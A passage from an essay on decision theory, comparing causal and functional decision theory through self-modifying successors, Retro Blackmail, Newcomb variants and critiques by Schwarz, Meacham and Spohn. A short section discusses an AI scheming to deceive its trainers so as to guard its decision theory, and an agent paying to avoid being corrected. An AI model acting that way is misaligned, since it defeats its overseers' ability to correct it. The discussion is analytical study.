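| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| Defect if red, cooperate if blue | 3 | 0 |

If the agent at seven cares only about the original, the last policy is the best one. The copy will follow it too, cooperating even though it sees that it is blue and knows that cooperating leaves it with nothing. The successor in the desert case likewise pays the driver after reaching town.

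Whether a selfish agent wants this depends on whom it counts as itself before the copying. Let *w* be the weight it gives to the original's payoff and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to the copy's. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 whatever *w* is, and the policy that sacrifices the copy is worth 3*w*. The agent prefers the sacrifice if *w* is greater than 2/3. If it regards both future players as equally itself, *w* is 1/2, the sacrifice is worth 1.5, and it installs cooperation. (Randomising doesn't help, because the value of a mixed policy is an average of the values of the pure ones.)

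The formula for V(π) doesn't determine *w*, which is part of the agent's values. Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* distinguishes several ways of designing a selfish agent. One design builds a detailed description of a particular individual into the agent's utility function. If that description picks out the original body, *w* is 1 and the agent values the copy only as a tool. In another design, the agent's values depend on its own perceptions. Both players will be continuations of the agent that has those perceptions before the copying, so it isn't obvious that one should count for more.

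The discussion of Dai's post includes a simpler case of the same kind. Somebody will copy an egoist and then offer one of the resulting people a choice between one unit of pleasure for themselves and two units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist wants whoever gets the choice to choose the two units for the other, but an egoist who gets the choice will keep the one unit. The original egoist therefore has a reason to become another kind of agent, provided it gives the two futures similar weight. If its weight before the copying on the person who gets the choice is *w*, keeping the unit is worth *w* and giving is worth 2(1 − *w*), so an egoist with *w* above 2/3 has no such reason to change.

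These cases don't separate the successor from every version of LDT. An LDT agent that chose a policy before the copying, and cared only about the original body, would also sacrifice the copy. Two LDT agents that each care about their own payoff at the time of play, and see that they are reasoning in the same way about "me" and "the other one", would cooperate despite the paint. So we can't predict what the successor will do with a clone from the summary "LDT about correlations formed after 7am" unless we also know whose payoff the agent cared about at 7am.

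### Rewriting oneself and building two machines

The participant who answered the voting example also pointed out that the procedure an agent should adopt may differ from the one it should build into others. If a programmer who follows CDT is building twin machines, wants both to do well, and expects them to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, the programmer should make them cooperate. But if a CDT agent starts out as one of the twins and can rewrite only itself, it should make itself defect.

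Both recommendations come from the same formula. The programmer's one act fixes both programs, so it causes both twins' moves. If the programmer weights the two machines equally, the average payoff is 2 when both cooperate, 1.5 when only one does and 1 when both defect. The twin's act fixes only one program, so defection is worth 1 more, as it was for the agent that could rewrite itself only after the copying.

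The outcome depends on how many players a single installation affects. If two programmers who learned from the same textbook each build one of the machines, neither affects what the other writes, so each will build a defector. They are in the same position as the people who attended the same lecture.

A machine built from scratch also has much less history before the cutoff. Other people had two decades to study the woman who changed at 20, but nobody can have scanned a machine before it existed. This partly explains why rival decision theories may disagree rather little about what to build into AI systems, as the participant tentatively suggested. The agreement is still incomplete, because the machine will take both boxes from a predictor who studied the programmer beforehand, which FDT would not do.

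### A corrected rule

Let *E* be anything outside the agent that may match its choice, such as a full box, a copy's move or a friend's vote. The successor takes the match into account only if, for some policies π and π′ that the agent could have installed,

Pₜ(*E* | do(install π)) ≠ Pₜ(*E* | do(install π′)).

With the usual sums in Newcomb's problem, a policy of one-boxing must also raise the probability that box B is full by more than 0.1 percentage points to make up for the lost $1,000.

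The successor follows the policy that looked best at the moment of installation, by the values and probabilities the agent had then. It treats other agents' predictions and choices as depending on its policy to the extent that installing a different policy would have changed them. It treats every other correlation as a coincidence, including those that arise later from a common cause. In short, it is "LDT about what the installation affects, CDT about everything else", provided that adding exceptions carries no penalty and other agents respond only to what the successor would do, not to which program it runs.

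## Where does the successor still lose?

In Newcomb's problem, the successor misses out on a prize because it treats an old prediction as fixed. It can lose more when someone has an old copy of the agent's program, because they can use the copy to work out which threats the agent will give in to.

### Blackmail with an old copy of the code

In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, a wealthy AI system plays the stock market. A researcher known for her honesty has a copy of the system's original source code, and she can perfectly predict any program she can read. She also has a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the system $150 million each. Once she releases it, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the system will deactivate it. She dislikes risk, so she will release it only if she is confident that the system will pay.

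After the researcher gets the code but before she decides, the system, which knows the whole situation, has a chance to rewrite itself. The researcher also knows about this chance, so her forecast has to include what the original program will do with it.

If she were going to read the new program, a CDT agent would install a policy of refusing to pay, because that would cause her to leave the agent alone. But she bases her forecast on the old program, so nothing the agent installs can change it. Let *b* be the agent's probability that she will release the virus.

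| Choice | If she holds back | If she releases the virus | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install refusal | $0 | $150 million | $150 million × *b* |
| Remain willing to pay | $0 | $100 million | $100 million × *b* |

Refusal is worse by $50 million × *b*. An agent certain that she will hold back is indifferent, but with any doubt it prefers to stay willing to pay.

Soares and Fallenstein explain why the agent does not commit itself to refusing payment. The researcher bases her decision on what an instance of the agent that starts from the original code would do. If that instance commits itself to refusing, she will not release the virus, whatever the real agent does. If it doesn't, she will release the virus, and the real agent will be better off if it can still pay. The real agent therefore does not modify itself. The instance reasons the same way, so the researcher releases the virus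 and the agent loses $100 million.

The agent might even pay to avoid being repaired. If it is sure that the instance will turn down the patch, *b* is 1, and Soares and Fallenstein note that it would give up $49 million to stop anyone from making it refuse. It would then pay the researcher as well, losing $149 million in total while believing it had saved $1 million.

They contrast this with an agent that refuses. This agent reasons that the instance runs the same program and is considering the same patch, so it will reach the same conclusion. If the agent installs refusal, so does the instance, and the researcher never releases the virus. If the agent decides against it, so does the instance, and the researcher releases the virus. The agent loses nothing in the first case and $100 million in the second, so it installs refusal. The two agents have the same values and the same facts, and disagree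 only about whether the instance's decision would change if their own did.

Rewriting itself before the theft would not help the CDT agent. The rewrite does not change what its original program was, and the researcher can use a backup of that program just as well as a stolen copy.

### What counts as losing?

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and deny that the agent made a mistake. Once the virus is out, agents who pay lose $100 million and agents who refuse lose $150 million. Refusers do better only if we also count the cases in which the researcher foresees their refusal and so never releases the virus.

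Yudkowsky and Soares do count those cases. They compare theories by how much utility their followers can expect on average. But they admit that the set of problems must be limited somehow, because for any theory one can invent a problem that punishes its followers. For example, a mind reader might give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT. They also imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It would do very well against a predictor who rewarded only its followers, but that is no reason to adopt it.

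Yudkowsky and Soares therefore restrict the comparison to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor cares only whether people take one box, not why. They say they know of no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

Retro Blackmail also looks fair, because the researcher doesn't object to CDT as such and would leave a CDT agent alone if she expected it to refuse. But she responds to the behaviour of the original program, including how it would use its chance to change, so the agent's present policy determines whether it pays but doesn't affect whether she threatens it. Suppose that after she gets the code, a stranger secretly changes the agent so that it will refuse, and nothing in the code would have let her foresee this.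 She will still release the virus, and both sides will lose $150 million.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a gap in their informal definition of a fair problem. Suppose somebody has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses this game, while agents who follow other theories may win. The game meets the definition because the punishment depends only on what the player does, yet it seems rigged against FDT. They suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with a CDT agent's result in the same game played with a copy of the CDT agent, but they have no general method for translating a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another. They also say they don't yet know whether FDT is the best possible theory, or even exactly what "best" would mean.

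The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had reviewed their paper for a journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that the definition of fairness assumes what it should prove. Causal decision theorists can agree that the outcome should depend only on the agent's behaviour, and then deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. They can give the same reply in Retro Blackmail, where, before the agent can choose anything, the researcher's forecast has settled whether she will release the virus.

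Schwarz also gives an example in which refusing looks absurd. A blackmailer threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin you unless you pay $1. You will never be in such a situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone else. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this would be insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. But he concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

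Whether the FDT agent refuses in this example depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. In a similar problem from Yudkowsky and Soares, the demand is $1,000 and exposure would cost $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens a refuser with probability 0.0009, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses. Above a probability of 0.001, it pays. If ruin costs $1,000,000 in Schwarz's example, the FDT agent refuses to hand over the dollar only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Anyone who has the letter and is about to refuse is one of the few refusers threatened by mistake. In that case the FDT agent takes a very large loss for the sake of a tiny average gain, and critics and defenders of FDT disagree about whether the average is what matters.

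Another of Schwarz's examples is meant to show FDT doing worse in everyday terms. You are deciding whether to have children. You know they would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You have reason to think your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you would probably not exist, so it advises you to have them. A CDT agent in the same position stays childless and is happier. A defender who calls this problem unfair because your father wasn't responding to your behaviour would have to say the same of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, since the copy isn't responding to the agent's behaviour either. FDT's defenders count that game among its successes.

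Schwarz would rather test theories on a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally do better on this test, though Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) proposes a more formal measure. It scores a theory under a hypothetical intervention that makes a whole population follow it, perhaps through education or policy. Sjölander shows that, under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is a new one, under which agents should maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility.

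In Retro Blackmail, which policy wins such a test would depend on when the intervention took place. If teachers persuade everyone to refuse before any blackmailer has collected information, nobody gets threatened. If they do it afterwards, and the blackmailers didn't foresee the lessons, the victims lose $150 million each instead of $100 million. A measure based on interventions therefore needs a starting date, just as the successor does.

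### Can a machine correct its own decision theory?

Soares and Fallenstein use Retro Blackmail to answer the objection that programmers might not need to solve decision theory before building a self-improving machine, because the machine could notice that its method gives bad results and replace it.

Soares and Fallenstein agree that a machine has reason to get better at hitting its present optimisation target, meaning its preferences and its counterfactuals. But it will judge every proposed change by that target. When a CDT agent considers the refusal patch, it finds a possible cost of $50 million and no benefit. A faster CDT agent would get the same answer. They conclude that programmers can't leave the choice of decision theory to the system, and that giving a machine the right preferences isn't enough.

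Yudkowsky made much the same point in a short remark, writing that CDT evolves into "a weirder system" rather than into FDT. In his view, decision theory has more than one stable end point, so a machine may lack features its makers wanted, however much it improves itself. He compares this to values, which a machine also doesn't correct merely by becoming more capable. In a later discussion, someone drew a parallel with probability. People who start with different beliefs often come to agree as evidence accumulates, but someone who gives a hypothesis zero probability will never come to believe it. Similarly, a CDT agent never comes to regard the researcher's forecast as something its choice could affect.

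Others think this problem matters little. In an online discussion of successors, one participant saw no reason to worry separately about what an agent will turn itself into. If we trust the agent's decisions, the participant argued, we should also trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. The participant granted that a poor decision theory would cause some losses in the short term, but thought other problems were far more pressing, such as getting machines to learn and search safely when people can check only a little of their work.

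The first part of this argument is sound, but Soares and Fallenstein can accept it. They don't trust a CDT agent's decisions when somebody has predicted them, and the decision not to install refusal is such a decision. The successor is no worse than its parent, but Retro Blackmail shows that we can't count on a machine with a flawed decision theory to remove every flaw by itself. The remaining disagreement about priorities depends on how often such a machine would meet people like the researcher.

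Yudkowsky expects the successor's losses to be widespread. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A CDT proposer who is sure that the other player will reject anything below $9.99 will offer $9.99 and keep one cent. Yudkowsky argues that an LDT player can exploit this, and that the proposer can't prevent it by building a tougher successor. The LDT player will have foreseen what the proposer would build and will stick to its demand, so the proposer sees no gain in building one.

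A critic asked how the LDT player would decide who counts as a successor. A CDT agent's actions may have countless effects on which agents exist later. Some people have followed CDT, so an LDT player that exploited every agent whose existence a CDT agent had influenced might have to exploit everyone. If it instead treated some kind of agent fairly, a CDT agent would build an agent of that kind.

This objection is a good one against a player who penalises agents for their ancestry, which would also be unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. It doesn't work against the researcher in Retro Blackmail, because she can do without a definition of "successor" if she can accurately forecast from the original code whether this particular agent will pay. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds if the LDT player has such a forecast and acts on it whatever the successor now looks like, but it doesn't show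 that every LDT player would be able to do this.

Even Yudkowsky thinks people might get away with building a CDT machine for a limited task, provided it thinks only about a narrow range of things and can't freely modify itself. The critic suggested that the first very powerful machine could prevent any rival from arising. That would protect it from later blackmailers, but only if it got that far ahead before anyone used its original code against it.

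Wei Dai has proposed that the machine reason about decision theory as philosophers do and adopt whatever it concludes, instead of judging each candidate by the theory it already holds. This avoids the trap in Retro Blackmail, since a philosopher who follows CDT can still be persuaded to abandon it. But Dai considers it a serious risk that a machine would do the philosophy badly, and Yudkowsky has long doubted that people could build a machine that reliably answers a philosophical question they don't know how to answer themselves.

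A machine might also resist others' attempts to correct its decision theory. *Decision theory guarding is sufficient for scheming* (2025) argues that an AI has a motive to scheme, meaning to deceive the people training it, if it knows that training will change its decision theory in a way it expects to make it worse at pursuing its goals. A commenter pointed out that CDT agents would welcome many changes to their decision theory. They would oppose the refusal patch, however, and the $49 million measures how strongly.

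### How much depends on who knew the agent before it changed?

The researcher can exploit the agent only under fairly special conditions. She needs the original program and must be able to work out from it what the agent has become and how it will respond. If the agent has spent years learning from a changing world, she may also need to know much of what it has seen. And she must act on this forecast without looking at the current program, or, if she does look, what she sees must not be able to change her mind.

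This last condition is fragile. Suppose that some blackmailers read the agent's current program before deciding, while others rely on the original, and the agent can't tell which kind it is facing. Let *c* be its probability that the blackmailer reads the current program. Assume the worst about the others, namely that they will certainly release the virus. Remaining willing to pay then costs $100 million either way. Refusal costs nothing with probability *c* and $150 million with probability 1 − *c*, so it is the better policy if

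150(1 − *c*) < 100, or *c* > 1/3.

A CDT agent that assigns a probability above one in three to a current reading will therefore install a policy of refusing. The researcher with the old code can foresee this, so she will leave the agent alone too. The successor then escapes retro-blackmail without treating her forecast as something it controls. This threshold is much higher than the 1/980 in the earlier two-predictor example, because refusing the wrong blackmailer costs $50 million instead of $1,000.

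The researcher does best by making clear that she is relying on the old code and won't look at anything newer. The agent has the opposite interest. One participant in the discussion of the ultimatum game pointed out that a successor might hide its history, or at least leave others unsure whether it had ever followed CDT. An LDT player that can't identify the original program has no basis for predicting the successor's behaviour. But hiding works only if nobody already has the program, and the agent may be unable to check that.

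These conditions rarely hold together for humans. Old friends remember what we were like but can't run us as a program, and most people who want something from us look at how we behave now. Software is easier to copy and predict. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face Newcomb-like problems often, partly because programmers base their own behaviour on forecasts of what their systems will do. Programmers also keep old versions, so even if a system rewrites itself in its first second of operation, its original code remains on its developers' computers, where a thief may find it years later.

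The successor loses little if the people it deals with study its current version, but it may lose a great deal if its first version is widely available and they can predict its behaviour from that. Nobody has estimated how common the second situation would be, and Soares and Fallenstein's example shows only that it is possible. The successor also gives up whatever it might have gained from cooperating with agents whose only connection to it is that they reason as it does, such as the distant civilisations in Oesterheld's argument. This is a loss only if such cooperation is worth anything, which causal decision theorists deny.

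Designers can close the gap when they write the original code, without settling the whole dispute. Schwarz suggests changing what the agent cares about. A CDT agent that is proud enough will refuse to pay even if refusing ruins it, and potential blackmailers will know this. In Retro Blackmail, the agent would have to value the satisfaction of refusing at more than $50 million. A CDT agent already in the researcher's power would not give itself such pride, for the same reason it would not make itself refuse, so its designers have to include the pride in the first version. A designer who follows CDT would do so, because the original code goes into every copy that a blackmailer might later obtain.

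## Does the power to self-modify mean that causal decision theory takes one box?

A CDT agent that can modify its code early enough gets the million in Newcomb's problem. Some defenders of CDT conclude that the theory never had trouble with the problem. In one online discussion, a defender called Newcomb's problem an exceptional situation with an artificial incentive to use something other than CDT, and thought that a self-modifying CDT agent could handle most such situations. Someone replied that an agent that uses CDT at some times and another method at others has replaced CDT.

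The defender's idea also appeals to people with no theory to defend. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, recalls an undergraduate class in which few of the one-boxers used EDT's reasoning. Many of them also wanted to leave the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent, even though EDT implies that one should take both. They argued that committing to one-boxing would make it likely that the million is in the box.

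### The argument and the objection

The defence runs as follows.

1. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself before the prediction will install one-boxing.
2. An agent with one-boxing installed takes one box and almost always finds the million.
3. If following CDT leads an agent to do something, then CDT recommends doing it.
4. So CDT recommends taking one box.

The objection starts from what CDT tells an agent to do at the moment of choice.

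1. CDT recommends an act only if no other act open to the agent at that moment has better causal consequences.
2. Once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, taking both boxes has better consequences than taking one.
3. So an agent that takes one box is not following CDT at that moment.
4. So the million goes to an agent that has stopped following CDT.

The two sides agree about everything the agent does but disagree about whether CDT recommends whatever it leads an agent to do. There is good reason to think it doesn't. Suppose a mind reader will pay $1,000,000 tomorrow to everyone who follows EDT. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself tonight, but can't change back later, will become an EDT agent. Next week it faces the smoking lesion problem and gives up smoking, although smoking does it no harm. If CDT recommended everything it led to, it would recommend giving up smoking here,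 but it recommends smoking.

The defender can retreat to the weaker claim that agents who start out with CDT need not end up poor. That is true of agents who modify their code in time, and it partly answers the complaint that CDT is bad for its followers. But it describes how these agents fare and leaves open which boxes CDT tells them to take.

### Two choices on one morning

The defence seems plausible partly because the question "what should a CDT agent do in Newcomb's problem?" can be about either of two choices. Suppose again that the agent can rewrite itself at 7am and that a predictor who is right 99% of the time scans it at 8am. The agent has already made itself a one-boxer when it faces the boxes at 10am.

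| | Choosing a procedure at 7am | Choosing boxes at 10am |
|---|---|---|
| What the choice can affect | The scan, the contents of box B and the later act | Only which boxes the agent takes |
| Value of one-boxing | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Value of two-boxing | $11,000 | $991,000 |

At ten the agent can be 99% sure that box B is full, because the predictor scanned a one-boxer, so taking both boxes would be worth $991,000. By CDT's standard, installing one-boxing is $979,000 better than the alternative, but taking one box is $1,000 worse than taking both. The two verdicts are consistent because they rank different options at different times. A participant in another online discussion called the earlier choice "meta-Newcomb" to keep people from confusing the two.

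A friend who follows CDT, standing beside the agent at ten, would congratulate it on the rewrite and then urge it to take both boxes. In 1997 the philosopher Eric Barnes accepted both judgments. He concluded that the rational act is to take both boxes, but that rational agents will usually take only one because they have rationally adopted the disposition to do so.

### The agent who didn't know

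In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns about the predictor only when it is standing in front of the boxes. Rewriting itself at that point can't change what is in box B, so the defence doesn't apply.

Perhaps the agent should have prepared for predictors in general, long before it heard of this one. Schwarz calls this pre-emptive binding and doubts that it is clearly a good idea, because of a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the demon who fills them has tried to predict what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She puts the million in the opaque box if she thinks the agent would take *both* boxes there, and otherwise leaves it empty.

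Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since the contents of the boxes don't depend on what they do there. But people who would one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000, while those who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. No policy wins the million in both problems. If the predictors never err, a disposition to one-box gains $999,000 in the original problem and loses $1,000,000 in the revenge version, so it is worth having only if the original problem is at least slightly more likely than the other.

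Schwarz finds neither problem more far-fetched, and thinks we can't say which disposition is better without more information about the world. A commenter answered that we face the original problem whenever somebody judges our character to decide whether to trust us, while demons who punish trustworthy people are rare. Schwarz replied that this may depend on too simple a picture of what people want. Most of us care about integrity, reputation and the other person as well as money, and a choice that looks like Newcomb's problem in dollars may not be one when we count these too.

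The commenter is probably right that the revenge version is rarer. Yudkowsky and Soares would also call it unfair, because the payoff depends on behaviour in a different problem. But fairness doesn't matter to a CDT agent deciding what to install. It installs one-boxing in advance if it expects to mostly meet people who reward one-boxers, and that expectation could be wrong.

Even an agent that prepares on its first day may be too late. Meacham describes a predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born. Nothing the agent does can affect this prediction, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000, no matter how much power it has to change or commit itself.

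### Who takes the box?

If the agent prepared in time, it takes one box at ten. Whose decision that was depends on what the agent did to itself at seven.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses agents who can bind themselves, meaning that they can irrevocably commit to a future course of action. In one of its puzzles, Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. At the end of each day in Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. Each offer is good, so Donald accepts them all and spends eternity in Hell. If he could bind himself to stop after some number of days, he would get to Heaven.

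Arntzenius and colleagues refuse to say that Donald's choices are irrational as a series. They argue that people face individual decisions at particular times, and that decision theory gives no grounds for criticizing someone who makes each of them rationally. If they are right, we must assess the choices at seven and ten separately, and a sensible choice at seven can't make the choice at ten rational.

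Schwarz goes further and denies that a bound agent makes any choice at ten, because it has become an automaton that carries out a plan without consulting its beliefs or goals. In his view, nobody can rationally *decide* to take one box, although a rational agent may end up taking one. If so, CDT guided only one decision that morning, the decision to bind.

Son-of-CDT isn't an automaton of this kind. At ten it has to find out when the predictor scanned it, whether the boxes are the usual ones and how much money is at stake. Schwarz describes how to get from the automaton to an agent like this. We might want to become agents who blindly do whatever successful agents do in each situation, but such an agent could instead ask which acts successful agents are disposed to perform, and choose them for that reason. Schwarz places FDT and Meacham's rule in this family, along with a theory by Justin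 Fisher in which agents assess dispositions.

An agent that deliberates in this way does decide to take one box, but by a rule that ranks the options differently from CDT. If the later self is instead an automaton, it makes no choice at ten. So the defender can't say in either case that CDT chose one box.

A CDT agent can choose one box at ten if its earlier act changed the payoffs. The agent who hired an assistant with a gun did this, but with the gun in the room it no longer faces Newcomb's problem.

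### Should a theory get credit for what binding would achieve?

A defender might accept all this and still say that CDT shouldn't be blamed for bad results that happen only to agents who can't bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues make this excuse for standard decision theory. Meacham points out that it helps EDT more than CDT.

Causal decision theorists often answer the complaint that two-boxers end up poor by describing cases in which EDT agents end up poor. Arntzenius offered one in 2008. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

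The predictor's news has no effect on the game, so a CDT agent ignores it and bets on the Yankees every time. It can expect to be $7 ahead after ten games. An EDT agent prefers to win $2 if it hears it will win, and to lose $1 if it hears it will lose, so it always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to be $7 behind.

But an EDT agent that can bind itself before the predictor speaks will commit to betting on the Yankees and do as well as the CDT agent. It will also commit to one-boxing before it sees inside two transparent boxes. If we excuse a theory whenever binding would have helped, neither case counts against EDT. Binding doesn't help a CDT agent whose choice was predicted before its birth, so that case still counts against CDT. A causal decision theorist who appeals to the power to bind therefore gives up a good reply, that EDT does badly in these two cases, and still has to explain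 Newcomb's problem.

Meacham rejects the excuse altogether, using a comparison with coin tossing. In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous, a man knows that Death has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. If the man had a randomising device that Death couldn't predict, his chance of survival would rise from almost nothing to 50%. The device would be worth having, but a man who has one is in a different situation, so we can't use its benefits to judge how well a theory advises a man without one. Schwarz is more sympathetic. He has argued that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomise, and is inclined to say something similar about binding.

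If Schwarz is right, ideally rational agents who hear about the boxes early enough would leave with the million. But they wouldn't have decided at ten to take one box, and the surprised agent would still take two.

### Sticking to a plan

Some philosophers think an agent can do the same thing without rewriting itself or having any special power to bind itself. On Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, an agent that has settled on a good plan has reason to carry it out, even if the next step would look wrong to someone choosing afresh. A resolute agent plans at seven to take one box, remains free to take both at ten, and takes one because it planned to.

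The rival view is sophisticated choice, where an agent predicts what it will want to do later and plans around that. A sophisticated CDT agent knows at seven that it will want both boxes at ten, so it doesn't count "just take one" among its options. Instead, it looks for a way to change or constrain its later self, such as a rewrite or an assistant with a gun.

Resolute choice is often attractive, but it isn't a way of following CDT, because at ten, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more to a resolute agent, as to anyone else. Resolute choice also doesn't help the surprised agent, who has only just heard about the boxes and has no plan to stick to. As Meacham notes, theories like McClennen's apply to agents who committed themselves at an earlier time.

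Following the best plan can also cost you money. In *A plan you shouldn't follow*, Schwarz describes two doors. The left door leads to a box with $7 in it. The right door leads to a black box and a white box, and you may take one of them. A psychologist has worked out which box you would take if you went through the right door, and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other.

Suppose you have no idea which box you would take. A plan to go right and take a particular box, black or white, is then worth $5, because the $10 is equally likely to be in either. The plan to go left is worth $7, so it is the best plan. But if you simply go right and take whichever box you find yourself taking, you will get $10, because that is the box the psychologist foresaw.

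The problem is that you choose the plan after the psychologist has made her prediction. If you had settled on "go right and take the black box" before she studied you, she would have put the $10 in the black box. A plan, like a rewrite of yourself, can win you the larger prize only if you make it early enough to influence the prediction.

### Newcomb Insurance

Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, uses a two-stage problem he calls Newcomb Insurance to argue that causal decision theorists can't treat earlier and later choices separately without undermining their own case for two-boxing. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* describes the problem and replies to Ahmed's argument.

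In the first stage, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. In the second stage, before anyone opens the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that she was right wins $25 if she was and loses $75 if she wasn't. Betting that she was wrong wins $75 if she was and loses $25 if she wasn't. The agent is almost certain that the predictor was right.

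| Sequence of choices | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

In the second stage, the agent should clearly bet that she was right, and it can foresee this in the first stage. If it thinks she expected one-boxing, it does best to one-box, which gets it $125 instead of $25. If it thinks she expected two-boxing, it does best to two-box, which gets it $25 instead of −$75. A CDT agent therefore one-boxes or two-boxes, depending on what it thinks she expected, and then bets that she was right.

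Whatever the predictor expected, one-boxing and betting she was right pays $50 less than two-boxing and betting she was wrong, and two-boxing and betting she was right pays $50 less than one-boxing and betting she was wrong. The usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that we shouldn't choose an act when we know that another would have left us better off. Ahmed thinks that whatever supports this principle for single acts supports it for sequences too. If causal decision theorists may break it for sequences, he sees no reason to respect it for single acts.

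Schwarz replies that an agent directly controls only the choice in front of it, and should treat its future acts like those of another agent. Two people who both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma know they would both have done better by cooperating. Neither could have brought this about alone, so neither made a mistake. Similarly, the agent in the first stage can't bring about a bet that the predictor was wrong, because it knows it won't make that bet later. Schwarz admits that the result is odd. The agent wants the same thing in both stages and learns nothing in between, yet the right choices under CDT depend on whether the agent makes them together or one after the other.

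I think his reply works against Ahmed, but it also counts against the defence of CDT by self-modification.

If the agent at seven should treat its later acts as another agent's, then when it rewrites itself, it arranges for another agent to take one box. A causal decision theorist who gives Ahmed this answer can't also count the one-boxing at ten as CDT's own choice.

In Newcomb Insurance, the power to rewrite oneself can even do harm if the agent gets it after the prediction but before the first stage. The agent can then fix both choices at once. If it leans towards one-boxing, it will think the predictor expected that, so two-boxing and betting that the predictor was wrong will look best. If it leans towards two-boxing, one-boxing and betting that the predictor was wrong will look best. Schwarz finds that the agent can settle only on an even split between two sequences of choices, worth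 $75 on average. An agent that makes the choices one at a time can one-box, bet that the predictor was right and expect about $125, as Schwarz's preferred version of CDT recommends. An agent that can rewrite itself before the prediction will install this sequence too, and expect the same amount.

### Spohn's earlier decision

A few philosophers argue that CDT recommends one box without any self-modification. Spohn (2012) argues this in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, after decades as a convinced two-boxer. He came to think that a theory whose followers complain that irrationality is rewarded must be a poor account of rationality.

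Spohn separates the act of taking a box from the decision that causes it, by which he means the whole state of belief, desire and intention that leads to the act. Causal graphs of Newcomb's problem usually leave the decision out. Ellery Eells had included it in 1982, and had supposed that some unknown factor lies behind both the prediction and the decision:

prediction ← unknown factor → decision → act

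On this picture the decision doesn't influence the prediction, so the agent should take both boxes. Spohn suggests that the decision itself is the common cause:

prediction ← decision → act

Now a decision to take one box makes it likely that box B is full. The two decisions have the same values as the two procedures that a CDT agent could install at seven. Spohn gets the same result by treating the choice of boxes as made before the prediction.

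He finds this most convincing in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, you will get the money whether or not you drink. You seem unable to form the intention, because by noon you will have no reason to drink. Spohn answers that you can decide to drink before midnight arrives, that this decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and that the money is worth a few hours of illness. Deciding, in his sense, also requires refusing to reconsider, and he acknowledges that his approach contains elements of resolute choice.

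Spohn still counts his view as causal, because every arrow in his graph stands for an ordinary cause. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he advises people to smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, he advises them not to have the desire, and so not to smoke. An EDT agent would avoid smoking in both cases.

The surprised agent is a difficulty because it seems to decide only after the prediction. Spohn suggests that this agent was committed to taking one box all along, by being rational, and discovers its commitment by deliberating. He compares this to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you may have held for years without thinking about it. He concedes that this explanation may be the weak part of his account.

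It is weak, because whether a rational agent would have such a commitment is exactly what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about. An agent that searches its mind and finds no commitment has to decide on the spot, too late to influence the prediction. If the predictor relied on the agent's DNA at birth, the DNA causes both the prediction and the decision. Eells described this structure, and Spohn agrees that the agent should take both boxes in it.

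### Perhaps the agent is the prediction

Another argument for taking one box keeps CDT unchanged and relies on the agent's uncertainty about where it is. A predictor might make her forecast by running a detailed simulation of the agent. The simulated agent would also see two boxes and wonder what to do, so an agent in front of the boxes can't be sure it isn't the simulated one. Several people, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2005, have suggested that this uncertainty gives a CDT agent a reason to take one box.

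Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out how far the idea goes. If the agent is in the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000. With a probability of one half for each, one-boxing is better by

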